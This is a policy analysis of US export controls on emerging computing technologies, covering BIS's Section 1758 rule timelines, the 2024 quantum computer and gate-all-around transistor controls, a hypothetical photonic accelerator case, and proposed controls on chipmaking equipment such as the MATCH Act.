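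| Rule | What it controls | Starting point | Time to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Five technologies, including post-quantum cryptography | Wassenaar agreement, December 2018 | 5 months |
| January 2020 | Software for analyzing satellite images | No public notice | Immediate |
| June 2020 | Chemical precursors and equipment for growing biological agents | Agreement among allies, February 2020 | 4 months |
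| October 2020 | Six technologies, including software for EUV masks | Wassenaar agreement, December 2019 | 10 months |
| October 2021 | Software for designing genes | Proposed rule, November 2020 | 11 months |
| August 2022 | Four technologies, including design software for gate-all-around chips | Wassenaar agreement, December 2021 | 8 months |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | Proposed rule, May 2022 | 8 months |
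| September 2024 | Quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors, among others | Quantum computing named in the 2018 call | Almost 6 years |
| December 2024 | Peptide synthesizers | Call for comments, September 2022 | 27 months |

BIS took 4 to 10 months when allies had already agreed on a control, and 8 to 11 months when it began with its own proposed text. The peptide rule took much longer because BIS started with an open question. The National Law Review's *BIS Proposes Designating Automated Peptide Synthesizers as a Section 1758 Technology* describes the opening notice as a request for comments on whether the machines belonged under Section 1758. These times exclude any work the agencies did before going public. They also exclude requests for comments that did not lead to a rule. For example, BIS asked about brain-computer interfaces in October 2021 and had issued no rule on them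 three years later.

The computing items from the 2018 call took longer still. BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, almost four years after it asked about them. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, a form of stacked memory, in December 2024, six years after the call. It used its general powers for both, and both were already established products with large sales. The section's best example of early action on chips is the control on design software for gate-all-around transistors, the successors to today's raised transistors. BIS imposed that control in August 2022, when the first such chips had just gone into production. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* notes that BIS published it ahead of the other items the Wassenaar countries had agreed on, because it met the section's criteria.

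BIS may issue another rule, "Critical Technologies Controls," which it sent to the White House for review in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda lists Section 1758 as the rule's basis but doesn't identify the technologies it would control.

### Why it has been slow

An export rule has to describe an item precisely enough for a company to tell whether its product is covered, which is hard to do before the product exists. Pelter told the commission that officials often can't tell which breakthroughs will turn out to be viable. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, said that experts can take a missile apart and list the components that matter, whereas artificial intelligence and quantum computing are largely know-how applied to widely available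 parts. Wolf (2021) adds in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that nobody had defined what "national security" means for technologies without a clear military use. Without that definition, officials don't know which of these technologies to control.

Foreign availability takes time to establish because companies hold most of the evidence, and much of it is about their competitors. Akin Gump advised firms that BIS would give little weight to a general claim that a technology is available abroad, and would need a foreign supplier's name and country and the product's specifications. Pelter said BIS often found that the United States was only one of several leading countries, and that China was close behind in many fields.

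The agencies also have to agree. BIS and the National Security Council set up working groups for particular categories of technology, with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The officials who understand a new field best often work for agencies that fund research and have little experience with export rules.

Fear of driving research abroad slows work on controls before anyone drafts a rule. If BIS says what it plans to control, companies may move their research to another country to avoid the controls. Wolf calls this the "export control Heisenberg Effect," after the physicist's principle that measuring something can disturb it, and thinks it excuses some official vagueness. But vagueness also means BIS gets less help from companies, which can't comment usefully on a plan they haven't seen.

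### The case for few and narrow rules

Pelter defended BIS's record mainly by arguing that controls work best when allies share them. If only the United States controls an item that other countries also make, the buyer gets it elsewhere, and the American firm loses revenue that would have paid for its next product. Wolf made the same argument against US-only controls but did not judge BIS's pace, saying that nobody could know whether it was too slow, too fast or right without a definition of national security. Allies had adopted the same controls on all but one of the 37 technologies that BIS had listed by late 2021, the exception being the satellite-image software. A working group could also be right to issue nothing, if it concluded that existing rules were enough. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) also asked for narrow, multilateral controls, though its members had sales to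 protect.

This is a good argument against the US alone controlling widely available technologies. It is less convincing as a defense of BIS's record under Section 1758, because most of those 36 controls would probably have been imposed anyway. Pelter said that BIS and the multilateral regimes had done much of this work before 2018, and Congress wanted the new process to add to it. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* similarly explained that the controls in the first rule were not the US-only controls companies had expected.

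Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that BIS was willing to write rules faster, but not by giving up on multilateral agreement. A year later, BIS restricted AI chips without waiting for allies. It could do this because American companies designed nearly all the best AI chips, so foreign availability was hardly a problem. Photonic processors are different because firms in China, Britain and Germany already make them.

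### Faster tools

BIS can skip most of the delay by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterward. It did this for the main AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023, and most recently for the November 2026 rule on data centers, which took effect three days after BIS filed it. Pressure from higher in the government may also have sped up the 2026 rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

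It is less clear whether BIS can use this shortcut for a Section 1758 technology. In 2018 Akin Gump read the section as requiring public comment before any control. But the text requires the process to include a comment period without specifying when, and it expressly allows interim controls. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) points out that another part of the same law lets the agency change its rules without prior comment. BIS issued both its August 2022 and September 2024 rules as interim final rules.

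BIS can both issue and suspend rules quickly. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to many of their affiliates, then suspended that rule about six weeks later. The suspension now runs until January 2027. A company deciding where to build a laboratory may find such reversals as discouraging as the control itself.

Temporary classification is for items that no entry covers yet. BIS created it in 2012 under the code 0Y521, where Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, such as A for hardware or D for software. BIS can use the code when an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or when it has foreign policy reasons to control the item. The control lasts a year, and BIS can extend it to about three years in total while it tries to persuade allies to adopt it too. BIS placed a temporary control on parts that help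 produce tritium, a component of nuclear weapons, and later moved them to a permanent entry. It also placed a temporary control on the satellite-image software, but that control expired.

The fastest tool is a letter telling a company that it needs a license. Section 1758 mentions such letters as a form of interim control. BIS sent one to Nvidia in August 2022, about six weeks before the general rule.

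| Tool | When it takes effect | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | 8 to 11 months after the proposal in recent cases | All exporters | Gives buyers time to stock up |
| Interim final rule | On publication | All exporters | Mistakes come to light after it is in force |
| Temporary classification | On publication | All exporters of the item | Expires if allies don't agree and BIS writes no permanent entry |
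| Letter | On receipt | One company | Competitors can keep selling |

### A photonic accelerator under Section 1758

Suppose that in January 2028 an American start-up begins sending customers samples of a photonic accelerator. It performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4000, and its control chip uses planar transistors. The density formula in 3A090 therefore gives no clear result, and BIS considers using Section 1758.

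BIS would first need to know what the machine can do. The best evidence would be an independent test of the whole system on a large language model. Officials would also need a definition that covers this product and its likely successors but leaves out telecom parts. They might base it on the number of weights a user can set.

To show that the accelerator is essential to national security, the agencies would have to estimate how much AI computing it could add in China beyond what Chinese buyers can already get. A chip that performs worse than a licensed H200 at the same price would be a weak candidate. The case would be much stronger if the agencies had intelligence that a Chinese military laboratory was trying to buy the chip.

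The test on foreign development would probably be the hardest to pass. BIS would need specifications, prices and delivery dates for competing products from Lightelligence, Lumai and Q.ANT. If Lightelligence's PACE 3 ran the same models nearly as well as the American chip, stopping American sales would mostly help Lightelligence. If the American chip were several years ahead, a control could deny China something it couldn't replace. Its effect would also depend on whether Britain and Germany restricted their own firms.

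The start-up could tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how much of its revenue comes from China and how many of its engineers are foreign nationals, since sharing controlled technology with them can require a license even inside the United States. Published work and fundamental research are exempt, according to BIS's *Emerging Technologies*. Lightmatter and Lightelligence have described their processors in *Nature*, so a control couldn't restrict what those papers reveal, but it could still cover unpublished manufacturing methods.

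No public record shows how long the agencies take to gather such evidence and agree, but 6 to 12 months seems a reasonable guess. An interim final rule could then take effect by January 2029. Starting with a proposed rule would add 8 to 11 months, putting the final rule between March and December 2029. If BIS began with an open call for comments and moved at the pace of the peptide rule, it would finish around April 2030. Going through Wassenaar first could produce a US rule by August 2029 if the members agreed at their December 2028 meeting and BIS again took eight months. But Russia is a member, and any member can block a new control.

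A temporary classification could be as fast as an interim rule, but BIS would have to time it carefully. If BIS used one in 2028 and customers didn't order in volume until 2031, most or all of its three years would pass before there was much to control or allies had much reason to act.

The faster tools mostly shorten the time between a decision and a rule, so they would save little of the 6 to 12 months spent gathering evidence. BIS could do part of that work before the first samples ship by drafting a definition and keeping a file on foreign suppliers. It would not have to publish the definition or the file, so the start-up would have less reason to move abroad.

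## The 2024 controls on quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors

BIS's fullest attempt to control computing hardware early is the interim final rule it issued on September 6, 2024. The rule covers quantum computers, which had little commercial use at the time, and gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), which were close to mass production at the world's largest chipmakers.

### A license for every country

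Most US export controls exempt close allies, but BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a license to send the listed items to any country. License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls") then lifts that requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The exception applies item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not GAAFET know-how gets it only for quantum computers. Where the exception doesn't apply, BIS presumes approval for close partners and denial for China, Russia and other countries of concern, and decides the rest case by case.

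This design lets a group of willing countries act without the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any new control. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's briefing *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing*, between two and eight partner countries already had matching controls, depending on the item. At first only Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for the exception on most items, while Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Spain qualified for some. The Netherlands had also announced controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls Including for Quantum Chips* (2024), but was not on the first list of qualifying countries.

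The US rule was early compared with the market, but several allies had already imposed controls. Spain adopted its controls in 2023, France's took effect in March 2024, Britain's in April and Canada's in July. Japan's followed two days after the American rule. In November 2025 the European Union added quantum computers and their cooling equipment to its common control list, which extended the controls to all 27 members. The US rule gave allies that had not yet acted a mild incentive to do so, because their companies could buy the American items only after someone had applied for a license.

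### Foreign employees

Whether an employer needs a license to share controlled technology with a foreign national depends on the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule therefore treats a Chinese-born engineer who has since become Canadian as Canadian.

For quantum and GAAFET technology, the rule requires no such license for nationals of most countries. It is stricter for nationals of China, Russia and other countries of concern, and its terms for them differ between the two technologies. A Chinese engineer already employed on September 6, 2024 may keep working on GAAFETs under a general license, which requires no application, as long as the employer reports to BIS every year. A Chinese engineer who joined the industry later needs an individual license. In quantum computing, the general license also covers new hires.

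BIS explains that more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States go to temporary residents, and that a license requirement for these workers would be "devastating" to progress in the field. Instead, the employer must send BIS, once a year, roughly the information that a license application would contain for each of them. When one of them leaves, the employer must report it within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether the person is moving to a country of concern. BIS can then require a license for any individual whose access worries it.

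Another general license lets American companies keep sharing GAAFET technology with partners in allied countries if the joint work had begun by the date of the rule. IBM, for example, had been helping the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus develop GAAFET production since 2022. The license doesn't cover work done at the direction of a company headquartered in a country of concern.

### Counting qubits and errors

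A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A program is a series of operations, or gates, and each gate sometimes fails. The new entry for quantum computers, 4A906, measures the failure rate of the C-NOT gate, which flips one qubit or leaves it alone depending on the state of another. If each gate fails with probability *e*, a program of *n* gates runs without any error with a probability of about

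(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per gate, a program of 1,000 gates succeeds about 90 percent of the time. At 1 in 1,000 it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 1 in 100 it almost never succeeds. A large machine with poor gates can therefore be less useful than a small one with good gates, and a limit based only on the number of qubits would not account for this.

The entry sets a different error limit for each size of machine.

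| Qubits | Covered if errors per 10,000 gates are at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 |
| 100 to 199 | 10 |
| 200 to 349 | 20 |
| 350 to 499 | 30 |
| 500 to 699 | 40 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 50 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 60 |
| 2,000 or more | Any number |

The error limits loosen with size because a larger machine can spare qubits for error correction, in which many physical qubits together act as one more reliable qubit. BIS says the tolerable error rate rises with the number of qubits and levels off at about 1 in 100 near 2,000 qubits. The controls also cover small machines because BIS thinks one with excellent gates could be easier to enlarge than a bigger machine with worse ones. The lower end is still cautious, since a single large server can hold an exact simulation of 34 qubits. That simulation takes 2³⁴ complex numbers, or about 275 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each.

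The entry excludes quantum annealers, which search for good solutions to optimization problems by letting qubits settle into a low-energy state. BIS gave no reason when it explained the entry, but two are fairly clear. First, annealers don't run programs gate by gate, so they have no C-NOT error to measure and can't run the algorithm that makes large quantum computers a threat to encryption. Second, without the exclusion, the last line of the scale might have covered a product already on the market. The Canadian-founded company D-Wave has sold annealers with more than 5,000 qubits since 2020.

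The best-known machines at the end of 2025 were mostly still below the limits.

| Machine | Qubits | Errors per 10,000 two-qubit gates | Limit at that size | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum's Helios | 98 | About 8 | 1 | No |
| Google's Willow | 105 | About 33 | 10 | No |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (China) | 105 | About 38 | 10 | No |
| Magne, planned for Denmark | About 1,200 | About 40, on the maker's earlier figures | 60 | Yes |

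Helios shows a weakness of a stepped scale. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would be almost the same computer, but it would be covered. A smooth formula would remove the incentive to build computers that fall just below a step.

Willow's error rate would have to fall by more than two-thirds to reach the limit for its size. But companies can improve size and quality together. In October 2025 the American company IonQ reported slightly less than 1 error per 10,000 gates on a prototype, and it planned to use the same technology in a 256-qubit machine. The limit at that size is 20 errors per 10,000 gates, so a machine that matched the prototype's error rate would be well within the controls. BIS wrote that it was aiming at a "near-term generation" of quantum computers, and it seems to have set the limits about right for that.

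### Cooling, and whether it catches superconducting computers

The rule also covers parts and equipment for building quantum computers. Many quantum processors use superconducting circuits that work at about 0.02 kelvin, just above absolute zero. Ordinary control electronics have to sit farther away, where it is warmer, and every added qubit needs more cabling, so engineers are developing CMOS chips that work inside the refrigerator. Entry 3A901 covers any CMOS chip designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin or below, regardless of speed, along with very low-noise amplifiers for reading out qubits.

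Entry 3A904 covers refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. BIS based this limit on the systems then on sale. Less powerful systems mostly go to basic research and more powerful ones to large quantum computers, though BIS concedes that the division isn't exact. The entry also covers two-stage pulse tube coolers, which cool using pressure waves in helium gas, if they can remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin. Many of the colder refrigerators use these coolers for their first stages of cooling.

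A superconducting classical computer uses similar circuits and temperatures but calculates with ordinary zeros and ones. It has no qubits, so 4A906 doesn't apply. An older entry, 3A001, does cover its processor. It controls superconducting digital circuits if the delay of each gate multiplied by the power it uses comes to less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The energy of one switching event is roughly the circuit's critical current times a physical constant called the flux quantum:

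0.1 milliamps × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

That is about 1/50,000 of the limit, so even designs that waste a lot of power would be covered at any computing speed.

The controls cover only some of the supporting equipment. A superconducting computer works at about 4 kelvin, so it doesn't need the coldest refrigerators. It could use the controlled pulse tube coolers, but Gifford-McMahon coolers, which are found in hospital MRI scanners, reach similar temperatures, and 3A904 doesn't name them. The entry also leaves out the large helium plants that cool particle accelerators, which would suit a data center better. CMOS memory would need a license if it were designed to work beside the processor, but not if it were placed in a warmer part of the machine. If superconducting computers began to displace digital CMOS, BIS would have a good control on the processors but would need to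 extend the one on cooling.

### Controlling a known process and an unknown winner

With GAAFETs, BIS knew what technology it was controlling and which companies had it. Samsung had started producing them in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. The new entry, 3E905, covers the know-how for making these transistors in a factory, including "process recipes," the settings for each manufacturing step. It doesn't cover finished chips, design files or the vertical gate-all-around structures in flash memory. A phone doesn't need a license just because it has a GAAFET processor.

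The 2022 control on design software covers an earlier step, chip design. It applies to programs that turn a description of a chip's logic into a physical layout or optimize its power and timing, if they are specially designed for developing GAAFET chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most such software. The 2024 rule also added worldwide license requirements for some etching machines, which GAAFET production needs to remove material from the sides of a structure as well as from the top. These controls cover design, recipes and equipment, each of which has few suppliers.

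Engineers were building qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, silicon and light, and any of these might become the standard, so nobody could draw up a similar list for quantum computing. BIS instead based its control, 4A906, on the performance of the whole machine. It applies to all these types, including photonic machines that create qubits as they run and then discard them.

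The controls on parts are less neutral between types of qubit than the control on complete machines. High-powered refrigerators matter most for superconducting qubits, and the controls on purified silicon and germanium are aimed at qubits made in those materials. Helios uses trapped ions and Magne uses neutral atoms, and neither type needs a refrigerator that reaches 0.1 kelvin. If either type becomes dominant, the control on complete machines will still work, but the control on cooling will have restricted equipment that the leading quantum computers don't need.

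### What happened afterward

BIS expected the rule to produce 800 more filings, which would take about 400 hours at its standard estimate of about half an hour per application. That is a small burden for whole industries, but the estimate excludes the time companies spend deciding whether a product is covered and waiting for an answer. It also excludes effects on investment. Miller & Chevalier warned that the worldwide controls could require a foreign investor in an American quantum company to notify CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, even if the investor's country qualified for the license exception.

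Waiting for licenses may have become a bigger problem since then. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS processed license applications more slowly in the period it covers, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Slow licensing matters particularly for a rule that requires licenses for trade with friendly countries. QuIC, the European quantum industry's association, wants faster licensing and an easier route for sales to South Korea, but Ivezic's *Quantum Export Controls* (2026) notes that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licenses take.

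BIS asked for comments by November 5, 2024, on how the rule treats foreign employees. It asked how many people would need licenses if it withdrew the quantum general license, and whether companies would put laboratories elsewhere. The answers would also help with photonics controls, but no one has published a total for the workers affected by the rule. Berkeley Lab asked its staff to tell colleagues who might be affected, which shows that word of the rule reached working scientists but not that the rule changed hiring.

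The quantum and GAAFET entries seem to have changed little since. The January 2026 rule on AI chips revised the license review policy but not the control list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its November 2026 rule mentions no change to either set of entries. Controls on design software changed more. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers to stop selling a much wider range of design software to China without a license, but it withdrew the demand in early July as part of a trade deal.

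China has built a substitute for some of the controlled cooling equipment. Anhui News' *China’s First Single‑Core High‑Cooling‑Power Dilution Refrigerator Unveiled* (2026) describes a refrigerator from the Chinese company QuantumCTek that removes 1,700 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin, almost three times the limit in 3A904. According to the article, most foreign models with a single cooling unit remove 400 to 800 microwatts. This comparison somewhat overstates the Chinese machine's advantage, because foreign suppliers also build larger systems from several units. The Finnish company Bluefors (2026) sells one designed for more than 1,000 qubits. QuantumCTek planned its first deliveries for the second half of 2026, so it has yet to show that it can make the refrigerators reliably and in quantity.

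### Whether the controls slowed anyone

No public study has measured the controls' effect on China in either technology. The Chinese refrigerator could mean that the controls failed, because China now has the product, or that they worked for two years and forced Chinese laboratories to spend money developing something they could otherwise have bought. It could also mean neither, because Chinese institutes were developing such refrigerators well before 2024, and one institute in Beijing reached about 0.01 kelvin in 2021.

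Zuchongzhi 3.0 is no better as evidence, because its makers at the University of Science and Technology of China described it in December 2024, only three months after the rule, and had probably obtained their equipment before the rule. The United States had also blacklisted 22 Chinese organizations for quantum work in May 2024, so even if Chinese progress had slowed visibly that winter, it would have been hard to tell which measure was responsible.

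The same problem is worse for GAAFETs. Chinese foundries had no GAAFET chips in mass production by the end of 2025, but they also had no EUV machines, which the Netherlands has not let ASML ship to China since 2019. Lacking those machines would probably have held them back even without export controls on GAAFET manufacturing recipes.

A useful study of these controls would need the number of licenses BIS granted and refused under each new entry, how long BIS took to decide, and sales of powerful cryogenic refrigerators to Chinese buyers before and after each country's rule. It would also need delivery dates for Chinese quantum projects that had ordered foreign equipment. BIS already has some relevant data, because employers have been reporting their quantum staff from countries of concern since November 2024. Publishing yearly totals would show whether these workers were leaving, without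 naming anyone.

In an analysis reported in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, expects that restrictions alone will not decide who leads in quantum technology. It says governments also have to keep investing in their own suppliers. That seems right, because China can build many of the parts itself.

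### What photonic and analog rules could borrow

The quantum rule's sliding scale is the most useful part to copy. A photonic or analog chip also has a size, such as the number of weights a user can set, and a quality, which is how accurately it multiplies by them. A rule could cover both a fast chip with moderate accuracy and a slower one with high accuracy, without having to define how many bits an optical signal has. Accuracy should count for less than it does in the quantum rule, because errors in a quantum program quickly ruin the result, while many neural networks work well with 4-bit numbers. The rule would also need an agreed test of accuracy, since photonic companies have no figure as standard as the gate errors that quantum companies routinely publish.

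License Exception IEC would suit photonics because only a few allied countries have leading firms. The United States, Britain and Germany could cover Lightmatter, Lumai and Q.ANT without seeking Russia's approval, and other countries could join later. They could not cover Lightelligence in Shanghai, which would limit the effect on China.

The reporting rule for quantum employees would also be easy to adapt to photonic computing. It lets companies keep hiring, and BIS would learn which American firms were expanding in the field and where their employees went next. That could give some early warning of displacement, though it would also create paperwork and some unease among the Chinese researchers on the list.

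Controls on parts and recipes would transfer less well. Powerful refrigerators have few buyers outside research, but lasers and light modulators go into telecom networks and data centers by the million. 3A001 already covers some fast, efficient modulators for analog signals, and extending it much further would restrict ordinary trade. Recipes for photonic chips are also more widely known than recipes for GAAFETs, since many foundries offer them to customers. A recipe control might work better for some kinds of analog memory, which fewer companies know how to make.

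One change in the 2024 rule weakened the controls on analog hardware. Previously, 3A001 covered "neural network integrated circuits" of any speed. BIS deleted that line because the newer entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers chips used for machine learning. But 3A090 may not cover analog chips, so some that the old line covered may now fall under neither entry. Restoring the full line would again control many harmless digital chips, including slow ones. BIS could instead restore it only for chips that do most of their multiplication without digital logic, and add a minimum speed.

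## Extending controls to older and photonic manufacturing equipment

Export controls on chips can't cover processors that China makes for its own use, but a Chinese fab making photonic or analog processors would probably buy some of its machines abroad. The United States and its allies could restrict those sales, as they already do for machines that make advanced chips. However, the machines used for photonic and analog processors also make chips for cars, phones and telecom networks, and Chinese fabs already own many of them.

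### Where the line falls now

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that US rules sort chipmaking tools into two groups. Tools useful only for advanced chips need a license to go anywhere in China, and BIS denies these licenses by default. A much larger group of tools can make both older and advanced chips. BIS restricts those only when the buyer is a blacklisted company or a fab that makes advanced chips.

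Lithography machines fall on both sides of the line. The export list rates them by the smallest feature they can print:

feature size = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The US rules set *k* at 0.25. An immersion machine has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises its aperture to 1.35. With 193-nanometer light, that gives a feature size of 36 nanometers, within the list's 45-nanometer limit. A dry machine with the same light has an aperture of at most about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometers, so the main lithography controls don't cover it.

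For immersion machines, the rules also depend on overlay, how precisely the machine lines up one layer with the next. According to CSIS, the countrywide ban starts at roughly the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i. Chinese fabs that are not blacklisted and make only mature chips can still buy less precise models with a Dutch license.

The December 2024 rule extended US authority to foreign tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment, which could cover almost any tool. It exempts exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

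The export control list already covers some photonic tools. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, a distributor's copy of the main equipment entry, 3B001, includes reactors and molecular beam machines that grow the compound semiconductors used in lasers. It also includes powerful ion implanters for hydrogen and helium, which help make the thin films that optical circuits are cut from. These items were listed long before the AI controls. Exporting them to China requires a license, but BIS doesn't apply the presumption of denial it uses for the most advanced CMOS tools.

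Restricting mature tools would be a change of policy. In its 2023 equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described a "scalpel approach" that interferes with ordinary trade as little as possible. In its December 2024 rule, BIS repeated that it had designed the controls to avoid disrupting global commercial supply chains.

### The machines on a photonic line

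A photonic fab starts with a wafer that has a thin film of silicon or lithium niobate on top of glass. To make the film, a supplier shoots ions into a crystal to a chosen depth, bonds the crystal to another wafer and heats the pair until a thin layer splits off. Lithography and etching then shape the film into waveguides, the channels that carry light. Dry lithography machines are usually good enough, though immersion machines give smoother edges, so the waveguides lose less light.

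The lasers come from a separate production line. Gases containing indium and phosphorus react on a hot wafer inside a reactor and build up a crystal a few atoms at a time. An electron-beam machine may then draw the fine grating that sets the laser's color. Packaging machines join the lasers, optical chip, control chip and fibers, often aligning them to within a fraction of a micrometer.

An analog memory line looks more like an ordinary chip line with a few extra materials.

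| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese alternatives | Ordinary products that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry deep-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | SMEE, in small numbers | Car, power and sensor chips |
| Immersion lithography | ASML; Nikon | Yuliangsheng, in testing | Memory, phone processors, 28 nm chips |
| Electron-beam writing | JEOL, Elionix, NuFlare (Japan); Raith (Germany); IMS (Austria) | Mostly university and institute machines | Photomasks, telecom lasers |
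| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); Oxford Instruments (UK) | AMEC, NAURA | Nearly all chips, airbag sensors |
| Laser growth | Aixtron (Germany); Veeco (US); Taiyo Nippon Sanso (Japan); Riber (France) | AMEC, mainly for LEDs | Telecom lasers, lamps, pulse oximeters |
| Lithium niobate films | Implanters from Axcelis (US) and Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan) | NanoLN leads in finished wafers | Telecom modulators, phone filters |
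| Wafer bonding | EV Group (Austria); SUSS (Germany); Tokyo Electron | Piotech | Camera sensors, flash memory |
| Optical testing | FormFactor, Keysight (US) | Semight | Data center links |
| Packaging | Besi (Netherlands); ASMPT (Singapore) | ficonTEC, a German firm with a Chinese owner | Data center links, lidar |

Few of these steps would make good chokepoints. China is strong in etching, and in 2015 the US Commerce Department found that a Chinese company already made plasma etchers comparable to American ones. In 2025, the Suzhou company RoboTechnik completed its purchase of ficonTEC, which makes equipment for assembling photonic parts. The best candidates are reactors for indium phosphide lasers and the fastest electron-beam writers, because the Chinese versions are less proven.

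Controls on older lithography machines might not limit production of photonic processors much. Suppose a Chinese company wants to make a million processors a year, each with a 500-square-millimeter optical chip and 16 lasers. About 115 of these chips fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. If half of them work, the company needs about 17,000 wafers, or about 520,000 exposures at 30 per wafer. A modern lithography machine can in theory make more than 2 million exposures a year, so one machine running at a quarter of that rate would be enough. The chips that control the optical chips, if made at 28 nanometers, would need immersion machines for their finest layers, but perhaps for only 10 exposures per wafer.

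Making the lasers also takes little equipment. If each laser takes up a square millimeter and half of them work, a 150-millimeter wafer supplies more than 500 processors, so a million processors need about 1,900 wafers. Each wafer needs three rounds of growth, and a reactor that can put eight wafers a day through one round would take about two years to finish them all. Two or three reactors could supply the program in a year.

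These figures are invented, but even if real yields were ten times worse, the program would need only a small part of the equipment that China already has. Once a photonic processor works, blocking sales of new tools would do little to keep China from mass-producing it. Tool controls could do more before then, by making it harder for laboratories to develop the process.

### Proposals aimed at advanced chips

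The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern advanced CMOS chips made on older immersion machines, rather than a change in computing hardware. Since 2022, SMIC has sold 7-nanometer chips made on such machines with several exposures per layer.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes banning exports of all immersion machines to China and ending maintenance of those already there. The United States would bring Germany and South Korea into its existing arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan, and would use its authority over foreign tools only if the allies refused.

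*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), similarly recommends that Congress tell BIS to classify lithography tools by what they can do, using measures such as wavelength, aperture and overlay, rather than by the buyer's stated use. It also recommends that BIS presume denial of license applications for all of China, and that allies stop servicing any machine there that meets the new thresholds. Fedasiuk and Torres stress that this would not halt every sale of deep-ultraviolet machines, so most dry ones would presumably stay available.

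The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, has much the same aim. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes its target as "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries can't build. Representatives introduced the House version on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Both versions give allies a deadline to match US controls and require the Commerce Department to apply those controls to the companies of allies that miss it.

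| | House substitute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 |
| Lithography | In effect, all immersion machines | All immersion machines |
| Other tools | Everything in 3B001 and 3B002, among others | Everything that already needs a license, plus tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt and vertical chip connections |
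| Servicing | License needed | License needed, with a policy of denial |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The House column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the Senate column from the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The two versions are identical in substance on lithography but differ on the deadline and the expiry date, although ChinaTalk's June analysis, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, calls them identical in substance.

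### What the bill would catch by accident

Both versions would restrict some photonic tools, though neither mentions photonics. The House text covers everything in 3B001, which includes the laser reactors, molecular beam machines and ion implanters. BIS would presume denial for sales it now reviews, and servicing these tools anywhere in China would require a license. The Senate text also covers them because they already need a license.

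This would mainly restrict the wrong sales, because most reactors of this type grow gallium nitride for LEDs and power chips, a market AMEC already supplies in China. The bill has a test for Chinese substitutes. In the U.S. Senate version, a tool escapes control if Chinese suppliers can meet 75 percent of demand with machines that foreign chipmakers would be equally willing to use. But the test doesn't apply to tools that the bill names directly, so Aixtron could lose its Chinese LED customers to AMEC.

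The Senate's additions would affect other post-CMOS hardware. Flash makers use cryogenic etching to drill through tall stacks of memory cells, so the bill would make it harder for China to build analog processors from the newest flash. The tools that make vertical connections through a chip also help to stack optical and electronic chips.

One sentence in the Senate bill is probably broader than its sponsors intended. It covers equipment that needs a license for "any destination in a country of concern." Those countries include North Korea, and almost any chip tool needs a license to go there, so a court or a cautious exporter could read the sentence as covering ordinary mature tools.

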